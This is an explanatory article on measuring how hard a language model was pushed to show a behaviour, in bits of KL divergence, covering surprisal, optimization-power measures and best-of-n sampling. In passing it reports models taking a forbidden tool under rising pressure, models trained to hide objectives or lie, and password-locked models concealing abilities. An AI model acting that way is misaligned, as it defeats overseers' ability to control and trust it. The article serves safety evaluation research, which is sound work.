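# KL divergence and bits of optimization as a common measure of elicitation pressure on language models

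## What elicitation pressure is, and why one would measure it in bits

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token in a response gives the probability of the whole response. So for any input, a model is a probability distribution over outputs, and researchers who look at it this way call it a policy. Elicitation is any procedure meant to make a model show a behaviour that it rarely or never shows unprompted. Elicitation pressure is how much elicitation it took to make the behaviour appear.

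There are four common ways to elicit a behaviour from a language model. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further, either on examples of the behaviour or with a reward for it. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers without changing the weights, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. Prompt search tries many wordings of the input until one produces the behaviour.

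Each of these replaces one distribution over outputs with another. This suggests measuring all four in bits, as the divergence of the new distribution from the reference policy, which is the model before any pressure was applied.

### Effort as a safety margin

Interest in such a unit comes mostly from safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) applied the idea to advanced AI and sorted the possible arguments into four groups: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or credible AI advisors judge it safe. Elicitation effort is relevant to the arguments from inability and trustworthiness. Evaluators can support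 the first by trying hard to bring out a dangerous skill and failing, and the second by showing that a model with the skill misuses it only under extreme pressure.

In the trustworthiness case, the developer would like to claim a safety margin, like an engineer who knows both the load a beam will carry and the load that would break it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made roughly this kind of argument in its February 2026 risk report. Its researchers had deliberately tried to train misaligned models. Small modifications to the production training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment, and models trained to lie about certain things admitted it when pressed. In one study, researchers used "heavy-handed training tactics" to instil a hidden objective, and then needed intensive adversarial training to stop the model from confessing it. Anthropic took this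 as some evidence that small deviations from normal training were unlikely to produce such a model, but noted that most of the models in those studies were weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the report. (Anthropic has since raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).) The argument implies a margin but has no unit for measuring how small the small modifications were, or how far they were from the heavy-handed training.

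Evaluators who put numbers on pressure tend to build their own scale. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave models a task and two tools for it, one safe and one that the instructions clearly forbade. Calls to the safe tool always failed, while the model received twelve messages of rising intensity on themes such as deadlines, money or its own survival. Scale AI, which helped build the benchmark, uses these runs to compute Resilience, the average pressure level at which the model first takes a misaligned action, counting only the scenarios where the model failed.

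That is a margin, but level seven of twelve cannot be converted into training steps. The scale also omits some of what matters within the benchmark, such as the harmful tool's name. When Sehwag and colleagues gave that tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings about it, the share of harmful choices by OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

The problem is worse when comparing different methods. Suppose the same behaviour can be produced by fine-tuning for 300 steps, taking the best of 1,000 samples, adding a steering vector of length 8, or adding 40 tokens to the prompt. Nobody can say which of these pushes the model hardest. *The Elicitation Game* tested prompting, steering and fine-tuning on the same models, which hid their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. But it scored each method by how well it uncovered the ability, not by how hard it pushed the model.

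Even in a good unit, a measured margin would be only one item of evidence in a safety case. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that an evaluator's effort bounds the risk only if it covers the effort of anyone who later attacks the model, which is hard to guarantee for an open-weight model whose attackers include the entire machine-learning research community. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects to AI safety cases that rest on testing a finished model. It argues that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests.

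### Surprisal and KL divergence

The surprisal of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability under the reference policy. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. An event with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit. An event with probability one in a hundred has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, or 4.6 nats.

Surprisal describes a single event. To describe how far a whole distribution has moved, one takes the log ratio of the new probability to the old for each output, and averages it over the outputs of the new policy. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

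KL(pushed || reference) = Σ pushed(x) · log [ pushed(x) / reference(x) ]

where the sum runs over all outputs x. Take a model that, on some harmful request, refuses 99 times in 100 and complies once. A push brings compliance up to one half. If we count only these two outcomes, the compliant one contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) = 2.82 bits and the refusal contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = −0.49 bits, so the push moved the model by 2.33 bits.

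Real models have too many possible outputs to sum over, but one can estimate KL by sampling responses from the pushed model, computing the log-probability that each model gives them, and averaging the difference, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers already do this routinely, because a KL penalty that holds the new policy near the old one is the most popular way to keep reward-based fine-tuning from going wrong. In a post on Goodhart's law (the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target), OpenAI says KL "measures how much optimization we have done".

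### What it costs to force a behaviour

The whole proposal rests on one short identity. Let P be the reference policy and let A be the set of outputs that show the behaviour. Now restrict P to A: throw away every output outside A and rescale the rest so that the probabilities again add up to one. Each output x in A then has the new probability P(x)/P(A). The ratio of new to old is 1/P(A), and it is the same for every output that survives. The average of a constant is that constant, so

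KL(P restricted to A || P) = log [ 1/P(A) ] = −log P(A)

which is exactly the surprisal of the behaviour. Forcing a one-in-a-million behaviour costs log₂(1,000,000) = 19.9 bits, or 13.8 nats. OpenAI's post gives the same identity in terms of sampling: if one keeps drawing from P until a sample lands in A, the KL of the result is the negative log probability of A.

Restriction is also the cheapest way to do it. Let Q be any policy whose outputs all lie in A. Then, writing P_A for the restricted policy,

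KL(Q || P) = −log P(A) + KL(Q || P_A)

and since a KL is never negative, no method that makes the behaviour certain can come in below the surprisal. The extra term is everything else the method changed along the way. A fine-tuned model that always complies, but also writes shorter sentences and drops its usual greeting, has a larger KL than the behaviour itself required.

The same reasoning works for a push that makes the behaviour more common without making it certain. The smallest possible KL is then the two-outcome figure from the example above, and it depends a good deal on how often the behaviour has to appear:

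| Frequency after the push | Baseline 1 in 100 | Baseline 1 in 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 50% | 2.3 bits | 9.0 bits |
| 90% | 5.5 bits | 17.5 bits |
| 100% | 6.6 bits | 19.9 bits |

Saying that a behaviour "took 9 bits" is incomplete without its starting and final rates, because 9 bits can make a one-in-a-million behaviour happen half the time or a one-in-512 behaviour happen every time.

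### Why KL is not a distance

Engineers often speak of "KL distance", as does Lambert, who notes that the term is only colloquial. KL lacks several properties of a true distance, and each missing property can mislead someone who uses KL to measure pressure.

KL divergence is asymmetric. In the example, KL(pushed || reference) is 2.33 bits, but KL(reference || pushed) is only 0.92. The first grows large when the push puts probability on outputs that were very unlikely under the reference policy, which is what one wants from a measure of elicitation, whereas the second grows large when the push makes the reference policy's usual outputs much less likely. The identity would also fail with the order reversed, because the restricted policy gives zero probability to everything outside A, making KL(reference || restricted) infinite.

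KL also violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can never be shorter than the direct route. Moving the example model from 1% to 10% compliance gives a KL of 0.21 bits, and moving it from 10% to 50% gives another 0.74. These add up to 0.95 bits, but the KL measured directly from 1% to 50% is 2.33 bits. A developer who trains in stages and adds up the KL of each stage can therefore greatly understate the total, and needs to measure the final model against the original baseline instead.

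KL is infinite whenever the pushed policy produces something to which the reference policy gives zero probability. A language model's raw output gives every token at least a tiny probability, so in principle this does not happen. But many deployments cut off the unlikely tokens before sampling. If the reference policy has such a cut-off, KL is infinite when the pushed policy produces even one of the excluded tokens.

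### Per token or per response

Published KL figures are given either per token or per response, and the two differ by a factor of hundreds. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. The KL of whole responses therefore equals the sum of the per-token KLs along a response, averaged over responses from the pushed policy. Lambert's sample code sums the per-token values explicitly. Even a drift of 0.05 bits per token adds up to 20 bits over a 400-token response, as much as forcing a one-in-a-million behaviour.

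The per-token average can also hide pressure concentrated on a few tokens. If the first token of a 400-token response determines whether the model refuses, raising compliance from 1% to 100% may add all 6.6 bits of divergence at that token and leave the other 399 unchanged, for an average of 0.017 bits per token. The identity above applies to the set of whole responses that show the behaviour, so a statement about elicitation pressure should give the whole-response figure, along with the length of the responses and the prompts used in the measurement.

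### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of comparing methods in bits came up in a comment thread after Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, had published *We Need a Science of Evals*, a call for more rigorous testing. Its open questions included how much elicitation techniques such as prompt engineering and fine-tuning differ, and whether the differences follow regularities like scaling laws. A note suggested asking "How much optimization power is needed to elicit that behavior", and answering with a figure such as 10¹⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of computation) until the behaviour first occurs.

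One commenter objected that FLOP measure computation, and that optimization power should perhaps be measured in bits, if it makes sense to quantify it at all. Apollo's side replied that optimization requires computation, and asked what the problem was. The commenter agreed that computation is the right thing to count when estimating how many actors could afford an attack, but held that optimization power is a more mathematical notion, something like the bits of selection that an idealised optimizer applies to a search space. Someone then suggested that FLOP can be "cashed out into bits", and that an upper bound on the bits one method needs would suggest that another method could do the same. The informal version of the proposal, also raised in the thread, is to ask how many bits a good prompt needs to get a model to do something, compared with activation steering.

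Nobody answered it. The reply returned to computation and described possible claims of the form "model X is robust to Y FLOP of red teaming with method Z", where red teaming means attacking a model to test it.

The step from FLOP to bits doesn't hold in general, since a search can use a lot of computation, find nothing and move the policy by zero bits. But the intuition that a bound carries over from one method to another is partly right. By the identity, if a steering vector makes a behaviour certain at a KL of 12 bits, the behaviour's surprisal is at most 12 bits. Its baseline rate is then at least 1 in 4,096, so plain resampling would produce it within about 4,096 attempts on average. This doesn't guarantee that a prompt could also make the behaviour certain at 12 bits, because there may be no wording that produces the required distribution.

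Apollo promised in its post to explain the idea more fully "soon". No single document appears to have set out the whole conversion since, though several parts of it have been studied separately. Research on reward overoptimization, which includes OpenAI's post, measures best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning in nats of KL, with the caveat that "not all nats are equal". Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, have measured optimization power in bits for years. For fine-tuning, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) measures the predictive information that a model absorbs from its training data, partly to distinguish eliciting an old ability from teaching a new one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of severe behaviour under a reference distribution of prompts,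 for twelve models and one kind of behaviour, runaway use of computing resources. The negative log of that probability is a surprisal, but it is taken over prompts, whereas the surprisal in the identity above is taken over outputs.

Work on propensity, meaning how readily a model does something as distinct from whether it can, has mostly taken a different approach. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) presents what it calls the first formal framework for measuring propensities in AI. The study incited six families of models towards or away from traits such as risk aversion and estimated how far each one shifted, using a scale borrowed from psychological testing with rubric levels from −3 to +3. The scale can be used to compare how far two instructions moved a model, but no point on it corresponds to zero probability, and its units can't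 be converted into sample counts or training runs. The direct comparison the commenter asked for, which would measure a prompt and a steering vector in bits on the same model and the same behaviour, still seems to be missing.

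## Bits of optimization in agent foundations and their relation to KL

Researchers in agent foundations were measuring optimization in bits long before anyone thought of doing so for language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed the measure in two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. He wanted a number for how strongly a process steers the world. It had to apply equally to a car designer, a chess program and natural selection, without requiring knowledge of their inner workings.

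### Yudkowsky's measure

The measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline probability for each one, describing what would happen with no optimization. Take the outcome that actually occurred, add up the baseline probability of every outcome ranked at least as high, and take the negative logarithm:

optimization power of x = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

A process that hits a one-in-a-million target has exerted about 20 bits of optimization, which is the surprisal of getting an outcome at least that good.

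Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) gives the example of tossing three fair coins and ranking the results by the number of heads. Only one of the eight possible sequences has three heads, so that result is worth 3 bits. Four have at least two heads, so two heads is worth 1 bit. Seven have at least one head, so one head is worth 0.19 bits, and no heads is worth 0 bits. Without the ranking, every sequence would count equally, because all eight are equally likely and each has a surprisal of 3 bits.

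Altair calls this quantity absolute optimization and treats optimization itself as movement up the ordering over time. The bits applied in moving from one state to another are the difference between their scores, so going from one head to three takes 2.81 bits, and going back counts as −2.81. The ordering doesn't have to be anyone's preference. On this account, a ball rolling to the bottom of a crater is optimizing for being low. As long as the baseline stays fixed, the differences over several stages add up to the overall difference, unlike the KLs of successive training stages.

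Altair notes that a state drawn at random from the baseline has an even chance of scoring more than one bit of optimization power. With many possible outcomes and no ties, the average without any optimization is 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, whereas the KL of an unchanged policy from itself is zero. A policy that samples only from the best thousandth of outcomes has a KL of 9.97 bits and an average optimization power of 11.4 bits. The two quantities are closely related, but anyone who reports "bits of optimization" has to say which one they mean.

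### The choice of baseline

The same outcome can count as many bits of optimization or almost none, depending on the baseline. Altair imagines a probe that lands on a planet hidden by fog, rolls a long way, and stops at the bottom of a crater. This would be very surprising to someone who expected smooth ground, but someone with a map of the craters would have predicted it and would attribute hardly any optimization to the landscape.

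Garrett Baker objected to this feature in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of the proposals up to that point. He argued that if the bits depend on a prior, learning how an agent works should make its outputs count as less optimized, and a programmer who knows where their optimization algorithm will end up should stop regarding it as one. One reply was that the prior should describe a world with no optimizer in it. Knowing the agent well makes the result less surprising to you, but doesn't change how surprising it would have been without the agent. Baker responded that someone who knew everything would still find no optimizers.

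Another reply used the example of a robot that tidies rooms. If the room would be tidy with probability 1 in 2,048 without the robot, then the robot exerts 11 bits of optimization by tidying it. The figure rises as we become more certain that the room would otherwise have stayed messy. A sceptic answered that the untidied room is only imagined, and found it strange that a fact about a robot should depend on it. The defender's last suggestion was to run a controlled experiment instead, setting up the same messy room twice and putting the robot in only one of them.

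For language models, that experiment is easy to run. The reference policy is an actual model that an evaluator can sample from as often as the budget allows, so the baseline probability is a frequency rather than someone's belief. This seems to answer most of Baker's objection in the case of elicitation, but the evaluator still has to choose which model to use as the reference. Suppose a pretrained model shows some behaviour once in 100 responses, and safety training reduces this to once in a million. A fine-tuned version that always shows the behaviour is then at least 6.6 bits from the pretrained model and at least 19.9 bits from the safety-trained one. The second figure is the relevant one for assessing how robust the safety training is.

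Some baselines make bits of optimization useless as a measure. John Wentworth, another agent foundations researcher, counts these bits as the KL between the distribution with the optimizer and the distribution without it, which is the baseline. If a marble could be in any of 16 slots, and tilting the box confines it to 4, that is 2 bits. One reader applied this to an online game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs a second. An hour of play amounts to 36 million bits, so whatever a player can reliably bring about must already have had a probability of at least 2 to the power of −36,000,000. The commenter tgbrooks pointed out that this assumes a baseline of random key presses. If the baseline is instead a player who has walked away, the game receives no key presses, and a single press has infinite KL. The same problem arises when the baseline is a language model that always outputs its most likely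 token, because any other response has probability zero.

Evaluators also have to fix the target in advance. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, says that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and its list of difficult cases includes declaring after the fact that whatever happened was the goal. Evaluators of language models can easily do this by accident. Any particular 400-token response may have a surprisal of hundreds of bits, so an evaluator who reads a disturbing response and then defines the behaviour very narrowly around it will count a huge number of bits. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) raises a similar problem about timing, because the evaluator is free to choose when to rank the outcome. For a single response the natural time is the end of the text, but for an agent that works for days there are many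 possible times.

### Power and effort

Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that the measure does not account for how hard the outcome was to reach. The commenter described two buttons, one that produces the best possible world by your ranking and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, yet the measure assigns vastly more optimization power to pressing the first.

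One could try to account for difficulty in the default distribution. Tacos are common in Berkeley and rare in a desert, so getting one in a desert would count as more bits of optimization. The commenter had considered this but wasn't persuaded, because finding the right default distribution would require solving nearly all of the problem of what makes a task hard.

Yudkowsky answered a similar complaint in 2008 by saying that effort is a separate quantity. Effort depends on the searcher, since a problem that stumps one mind can be trivial for another, and he was measuring only the size of the target. A later comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* described power as what you can observe without considering how a mind searches, and effort as closer to the amount of computation, something like the number of steps times the computation each one takes. The commenter added that people sometimes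 call effort "pressure". This makes the phrase "elicitation pressure" awkward, since KL measures power. The KL of a steering vector is the same whether an evaluator finds it on the first attempt or after a month.

A reader of *Optimization* pointed out that if a measure ignores the number of evaluations and the time used, exhaustive search usually scores best. In that post, Yudkowsky had suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, and he regarded intelligence as efficient optimization in this sense.

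Dividing bits by resources works poorly as a general score for elicitation methods. With plain random sampling, a thousand draws will typically reach a one-in-a-thousand outcome, which is 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per draw. A million draws typically reach 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits per draw. The ratio falls by a factor of 500 although the method is the same. Reporting the bits and the resources side by side is better.

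### What one bit of observation can unlock

Wentworth also conjectured that observing N more bits of information allows a system at most N more bits of optimization. To make this precise, he imagined giving a system a random goal, then letting it observe something and act. He defined the amount of optimization as the number of bits an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome alone.

The conjecture holds in the simplest case. Suppose the environment contains a fair coin, and the outcome is 1 if the system's action differs from the coin and 0 if it matches. If the system can't see the coin, the outcome is 50/50 whatever it does. A system that sees the coin can produce either outcome, so one bit of observation gives it one bit of optimization.

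A counterexample then refuted the conjecture. Suppose the environment passes on a million-bit message only if the system also supplies a random 50-bit password. If the system can't see the password, it guesses right with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, and the expected optimization is about a billionth of a bit. If it can, the optimization is about a million bits, so 50 bits of observation add about a million bits of optimization. Even a single hidden bit can produce the effect. If the environment passes on only messages whose last digit matches that bit, seeing it roughly doubles what the system can convey.

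A 2004 theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd gives a bit-for-bit limit for a different quantity, the amount by which a controller reduces the entropy (roughly, the spread) of its environment. A controller that observes the environment can reduce entropy further than the best possible blind controller, but the extra reduction is at most the number of bits of information that its action shares with the environment's initial state. Whether one bit of information can yield more than one bit of optimization therefore depends on the definition of optimization.

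The password case resembles the models in *The Elicitation Game*, whose abilities stayed hidden until the prompt contained the right string. A short prompt can move a model's output distribution very far from its unprompted distribution, so the KL can't be inferred from the prompt's length. One reply to Wentworth offered language models as a loose counterexample. A raw language model makes a poor assistant, but turning it into a good one takes little optimization because it already behaves like one with a small but not negligible probability.

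### Attempts to count how much better an outcome is

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes. Achieving the second best of three outcomes counts as the same number of bits whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looked for a version that uses a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. This is difficult because a utility function has no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to every utility, or doubling them all, leaves the preferences the same, so it shouldn't change the number of bits.

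One attempt measured utilities relative to the worst possible outcome and calculated the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But adding an imaginary catastrophe with probability zero can push this score arbitrarily close to zero. Another attempt used Wentworth's method for converting a utility function into a probability distribution, so that maximizing expected utility amounts to minimizing a description length in bits. The review found that an extra bit on this scale is an extra unit of utility, so doubling the utilities doubles the bits.

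In a sequel, the same authors listed six conditions for a good measure. It should change smoothly, and neither rescaling the utilities nor shifting them should affect it. It should be zero if expected utility hasn't changed, and higher whenever expected utility is higher. A policy that mixes two others should get the corresponding mixture of their scores. They then proved that any measure satisfying all six is expected utility measured from the baseline's expected utility, with only the unit left open. They took this as moderately strong evidence that no measure meeting all six would be an interesting new concept, though a unit that depends subtly on the baseline and the utilities might still yield one.

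Yudkowsky's measure violates several of the six conditions. For example, if three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, an action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that has an equal chance of producing the worst or the best outcome has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

Scott Garrabrant proposed dropping the condition about mixtures. His definition starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, whatever the goal. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good as the actual one, so any disturbance beyond that does not count.

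The sequel measured the disturbance with KL(reference || pushed), while noting that other choices are possible. This order is wrong for elicitation, because making a behaviour certain would always require infinitely many bits. With the order reversed, Garrabrant's idea fits very well. If every output that shows the behaviour has a utility of 1 and every other output has a utility of 0, expected utility is the frequency of the behaviour, and the measure becomes the smallest KL(pushed || reference) that raises the behaviour to that frequency.

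### The least KL that raises a behaviour from p to q

That minimum is the two-outcome figure used in the earlier table, and a short argument shows why no method can go below it. Let P be the reference policy and Q the pushed one, and let the behaviour have probability p under P and q under Q. Suppose a grader reads each response and records 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The grader's output is then like a coin flip that lands on 1 with probability p under P and q under Q.

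The data-processing inequality says that applying the same transformation to two distributions cannot increase the KL between them. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives the intuition, which is that processing data can only make it harder to tell which of the two distributions the data came from. So the KL between the policies is at least the KL between the coins:

KL(Q || P) ≥ q log(q/p) + (1−q) log[(1−q)/(1−p)]

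The inequality applies only if the same grader judges both the pushed model and the reference.

Making a one-in-a-million behaviour certain costs its full surprisal of 19.9 bits. Making it happen half the time costs

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.000001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999999) = 9.47 − 0.50 = 8.97 bits

which is less than half as much. For rare behaviours the formula is very nearly q times the surprisal, minus the entropy of a coin with bias q. That entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin and zero for a certainty. The first part is also the average of Yudkowsky's measure, if the ranking only distinguishes responses that show the behaviour from responses that don't: half the responses score 19.93 bits and half score nothing, for an average of 9.97. KL comes out one bit lower because the pushed policy still leaves it open, on each response, whether the behaviour will appear.

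At low frequencies, making a behaviour more common can require very little KL divergence. Raising a behaviour's frequency from one in a million to one in a hundred makes it 10,000 times as common, but the minimum KL is only 0.12 bits.

A method meets the bound exactly when it changes how often the behaviour occurs and nothing else. To see this, split the KL into its parts. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, does so in an appendix. Write A for the outputs that show the behaviour and B for the rest, with a subscript for a policy restricted to one of them. Then

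KL(Q || P) = [two-outcome term] + q · KL(Q_A || P_A) + (1−q) · KL(Q_B || P_B)

The last two terms are never negative, and both are zero only if the pushed policy keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities within A and within B. One could build such a policy by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability q before each response. On heads, one samples from the reference policy until a response shows the behaviour, and on tails, until a response doesn't. With q = 1 and A defined as the top slice of some ranking, the result is a quantilizer, which some researchers have proposed as a safer alternative to maximizing. Real methods also change other things about the responses, so they have a higher KL divergence for the same q.

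### Why the bound supports a common unit

The minimum depends only on p and q, so it is the same whether Q comes from fine-tuning, steering, an unusual prompt or a filter on the original model's outputs. Training steps, vector lengths and prompt tokens lack this property, which is why this bound is the strongest general argument for stating elicitation pressure in bits.

It also divides any measured KL into a part due to the behaviour and a part due to other changes in the responses. Suppose that fine-tuning and steering both raise a behaviour from one in a million to one half, with a whole-response KL of 60 bits for fine-tuning and 25 for steering. The behaviour accounts for 9 bits in each case, which leaves 51 bits of other changes for fine-tuning and 16 for steering. Reporting only the totals would make the behaviour look much harder to bring out by fine-tuning, when the difference is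 entirely due to side effects.

The inequality can also be used in reverse. If a push has a KL of 2 bits, it cannot have raised the rate of a one-in-a-million behaviour above about 13%, however it was chosen. If a 9-bit push produces a behaviour half the time, the baseline rate must have been at least about 1 in 1,050,000, even if the evaluator never saw the behaviour in the reference model. Showing this by sampling alone would take on the order of a million responses.

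Wentworth used the same inequality to prove that bits of optimization can be lost but not gained over a distance. The KL of a model's responses limits the KL of anything that depends on the model only through those responses, such as whether its code passes a test or whether a reader believes its argument. This requires the rest of the world to react to a given response in the same way whether or not the model was pushed. The limit fails if the pushed model also gets a new tool.

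Evaluators should compute the minimum KL separately for each prompt and then average the results. Putting the average rates into the formula also gives a valid lower bound on the average KL, because KL is jointly convex, meaning that mixing pairs of distributions never raises the KL above the average for the pairs. But this bound can be very loose. Suppose the baseline rate of a behaviour is 1 in 100 on one prompt and 1 in 1,000,000 on another, and elicitation makes the behaviour certain on both. The minimum is 6.6 bits for the first prompt and 19.9 for the second, an average of 13.3. Averaging the rates first gives a baseline of about 1 in 200 and a minimum of only 7.6 bits.

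## Best-of-n sampling: from number of samples to nats

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest of the four methods to convert into bits. It keeps only the highest-scoring of n independent responses from an unchanged model, so we can calculate its effect exactly.

The scorer may be a reward model (a model trained to predict which responses people prefer), a program that runs tests, or a grader that looks for one particular behaviour. The standard conversion works well for reward models but can fail badly for the other two.

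### The standard formula

Each response has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. A response with u = 0.99 scores at least as well as 99% of the reference policy's responses. If scores are continuous and never tie, the rank of a response sampled from the reference policy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The winner's rank is below u only if all n draws rank below u, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, n u^(n−1). An ordinary response has density 1 everywhere, so n u^(n−1) is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of a response with rank u. The KL is the average logarithm of that factor over the winners:

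KL = log n + (n−1) · (average of log u)

The average of log u over the winners is the integral of n u^(n−1) log u from 0 to 1, which is −1/n. Therefore

KL(best-of-n || reference) = log n − (n−1)/n

Keeping only the top 1/n of responses would give a KL divergence of log n nats, by the identity for forcing a behaviour. Best-of-n gives up to one nat less because it is less strict. For large n, the response it selects is in the top 1/n only about 63% of the time.

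| Samples (n) | KL in nats | KL in bits | Chance of outscoring one ordinary response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 80% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 14.43 | 99.998% |

Best-of-4 sampling applies less than one bit of optimization, but the effect can be noticeable. OpenAI reports that it significantly increased human preference for answers from WebGPT, its question-answering model that browses the web. Beyond the first few samples, each further bit requires about twice as many samples, so OpenAI considers the method suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

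An evaluator can estimate best-of-n performance for every n up to N from a single batch of N responses. If the responses are sorted from worst to best, the one in position i is the best in C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) possible subsets of size n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting each response by its share of the subsets gives the estimate for that n. A batch of 1,000 responses therefore covers the curve from 0 to 5.9 nats, although the estimates get noisy near the top end.

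Yudkowsky's measure gives a higher number for the same procedure. The best sample's average optimization power is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n nats. For n = 1,000, this is 10.8 bits, compared with a KL divergence of 8.5 bits.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Researchers had used this formula as an exact value since at least 2020. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved that it is only an upper bound. The formula's derivation assumes that scores are continuous, but a language model's responses are discrete, and some can be quite likely.

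We can see why this lowers the KL by laying the responses out along a line from 0 to 1 in order of increasing score, giving each one a segment as long as its probability. Drawing a response is then like picking a uniformly random point and taking the response whose segment it falls in. Best-of-n picks n points and takes the response at the rightmost one. The position of the rightmost point has density n u^(n−1), so its KL from the uniform distribution is given by the formula. But the response identifies only the segment containing that point, and by the data-processing inequality, discarding information can't raise a KL.

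The example that Beirami and colleagues use is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. In bits, the true KL is

1 − h(2⁻ⁿ)

where h is the entropy of a coin with that bias. For n = 4 this is 0.66 bits, against 0.92 from the formula. For n = 64 it is almost exactly 1 bit, against 4.58. However many samples we draw, it never exceeds 1 bit, because the most that selection can do is make the better output certain, and that output's surprisal is 1 bit.

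The same ceiling applies in general. As n grows, best-of-n approaches the reference policy restricted to the responses that share the top score, so its KL cannot exceed the surprisal of drawing one of those responses from the reference policy. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) notes that the KL therefore stays small even for moderate n when many responses tie for the top score.

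Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ nats if every response has a different score and none has a probability above δ. For long responses this error is usually negligible, because each one is so improbable. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) defend the continuous approximation on these grounds in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. For short answers the formula can fail even at small n. When Beirami and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 9B model "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already a loose upper bound at n of about 20.

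They also proposed a better estimator. Take the winning response and compute its probability ε under the reference policy, which a language model provides directly. Let s = 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ be the chance that this response turns up at least once in n draws. The estimate is

s · log(s/ε) + (1−s) · [log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n]

averaged over many winners. If the winner was very unlikely to turn up, this is close to the standard formula. If it was almost bound to turn up, the estimate is close to log(1/ε), the winner's surprisal.

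The estimator followed the exact KL closely in all the artificial cases Beirami and colleagues tried, which included uniform distributions over 10 to 10,000 responses. In a harder case with only five possible responses, the best one had a probability of 1 in 10,000. The true KL levelled off early and rose again at around n = 10,000, when the best response began to appear. The formula did not capture this pattern at all, while the estimator's average tracked it. Individual estimates varied a lot, though, because they depended heavily on whether the rare response had appeared. On a few hand-picked prompts for Gemma, the estimator did considerably better than the formula on questions with predictable answers. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimator's average never falls below the true KL. They have not proved this, but they found no exception in tens of thousands of randomly generated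 tests.

### Sampling for a one-in-a-million behaviour

The formula often fails in elicitation, even with long responses. Suppose the scorer only checks whether a response shows some behaviour, and the behaviour's baseline rate is one in a million. The responses may all be different, but only two scores are possible, so nearly all the draws tie.

Finding the behaviour half the time takes 693,147 samples (a million times the natural logarithm of 2). The formula then gives 12.4 nats, or 18.0 bits, but the true KL is 9.0 bits.

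The formula is twice as high because it assumes that every search picks out an extreme response. In half of the searches, none of the 693,147 responses shows the behaviour, so they all tie and the evaluator gets an ordinary response. In the other half, the evaluator gets a typical example of the behaviour. If the scorer breaks ties at random, this is the coin-toss policy from the previous section, which has the lowest KL of any policy that shows the behaviour half the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same two-outcome expression as a lower bound when a perfect checker selects solutions to mathematics problems.

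So the 18.0 bits describe effort and the 9.0 bits describe displacement. The formula depends only on n, and apart from the small subtraction it is just the logarithm of the number of samples. The true KL depends on what those samples achieved. The two can differ by much more than a factor of two:

| Samples | Behaviour appears | Formula (bits) | True KL (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 8.5 | 0.009 |
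| 100,000 | 9.5% | 15.2 | 1.4 |
| 693,147 | 50% | 18.0 | 9.0 |
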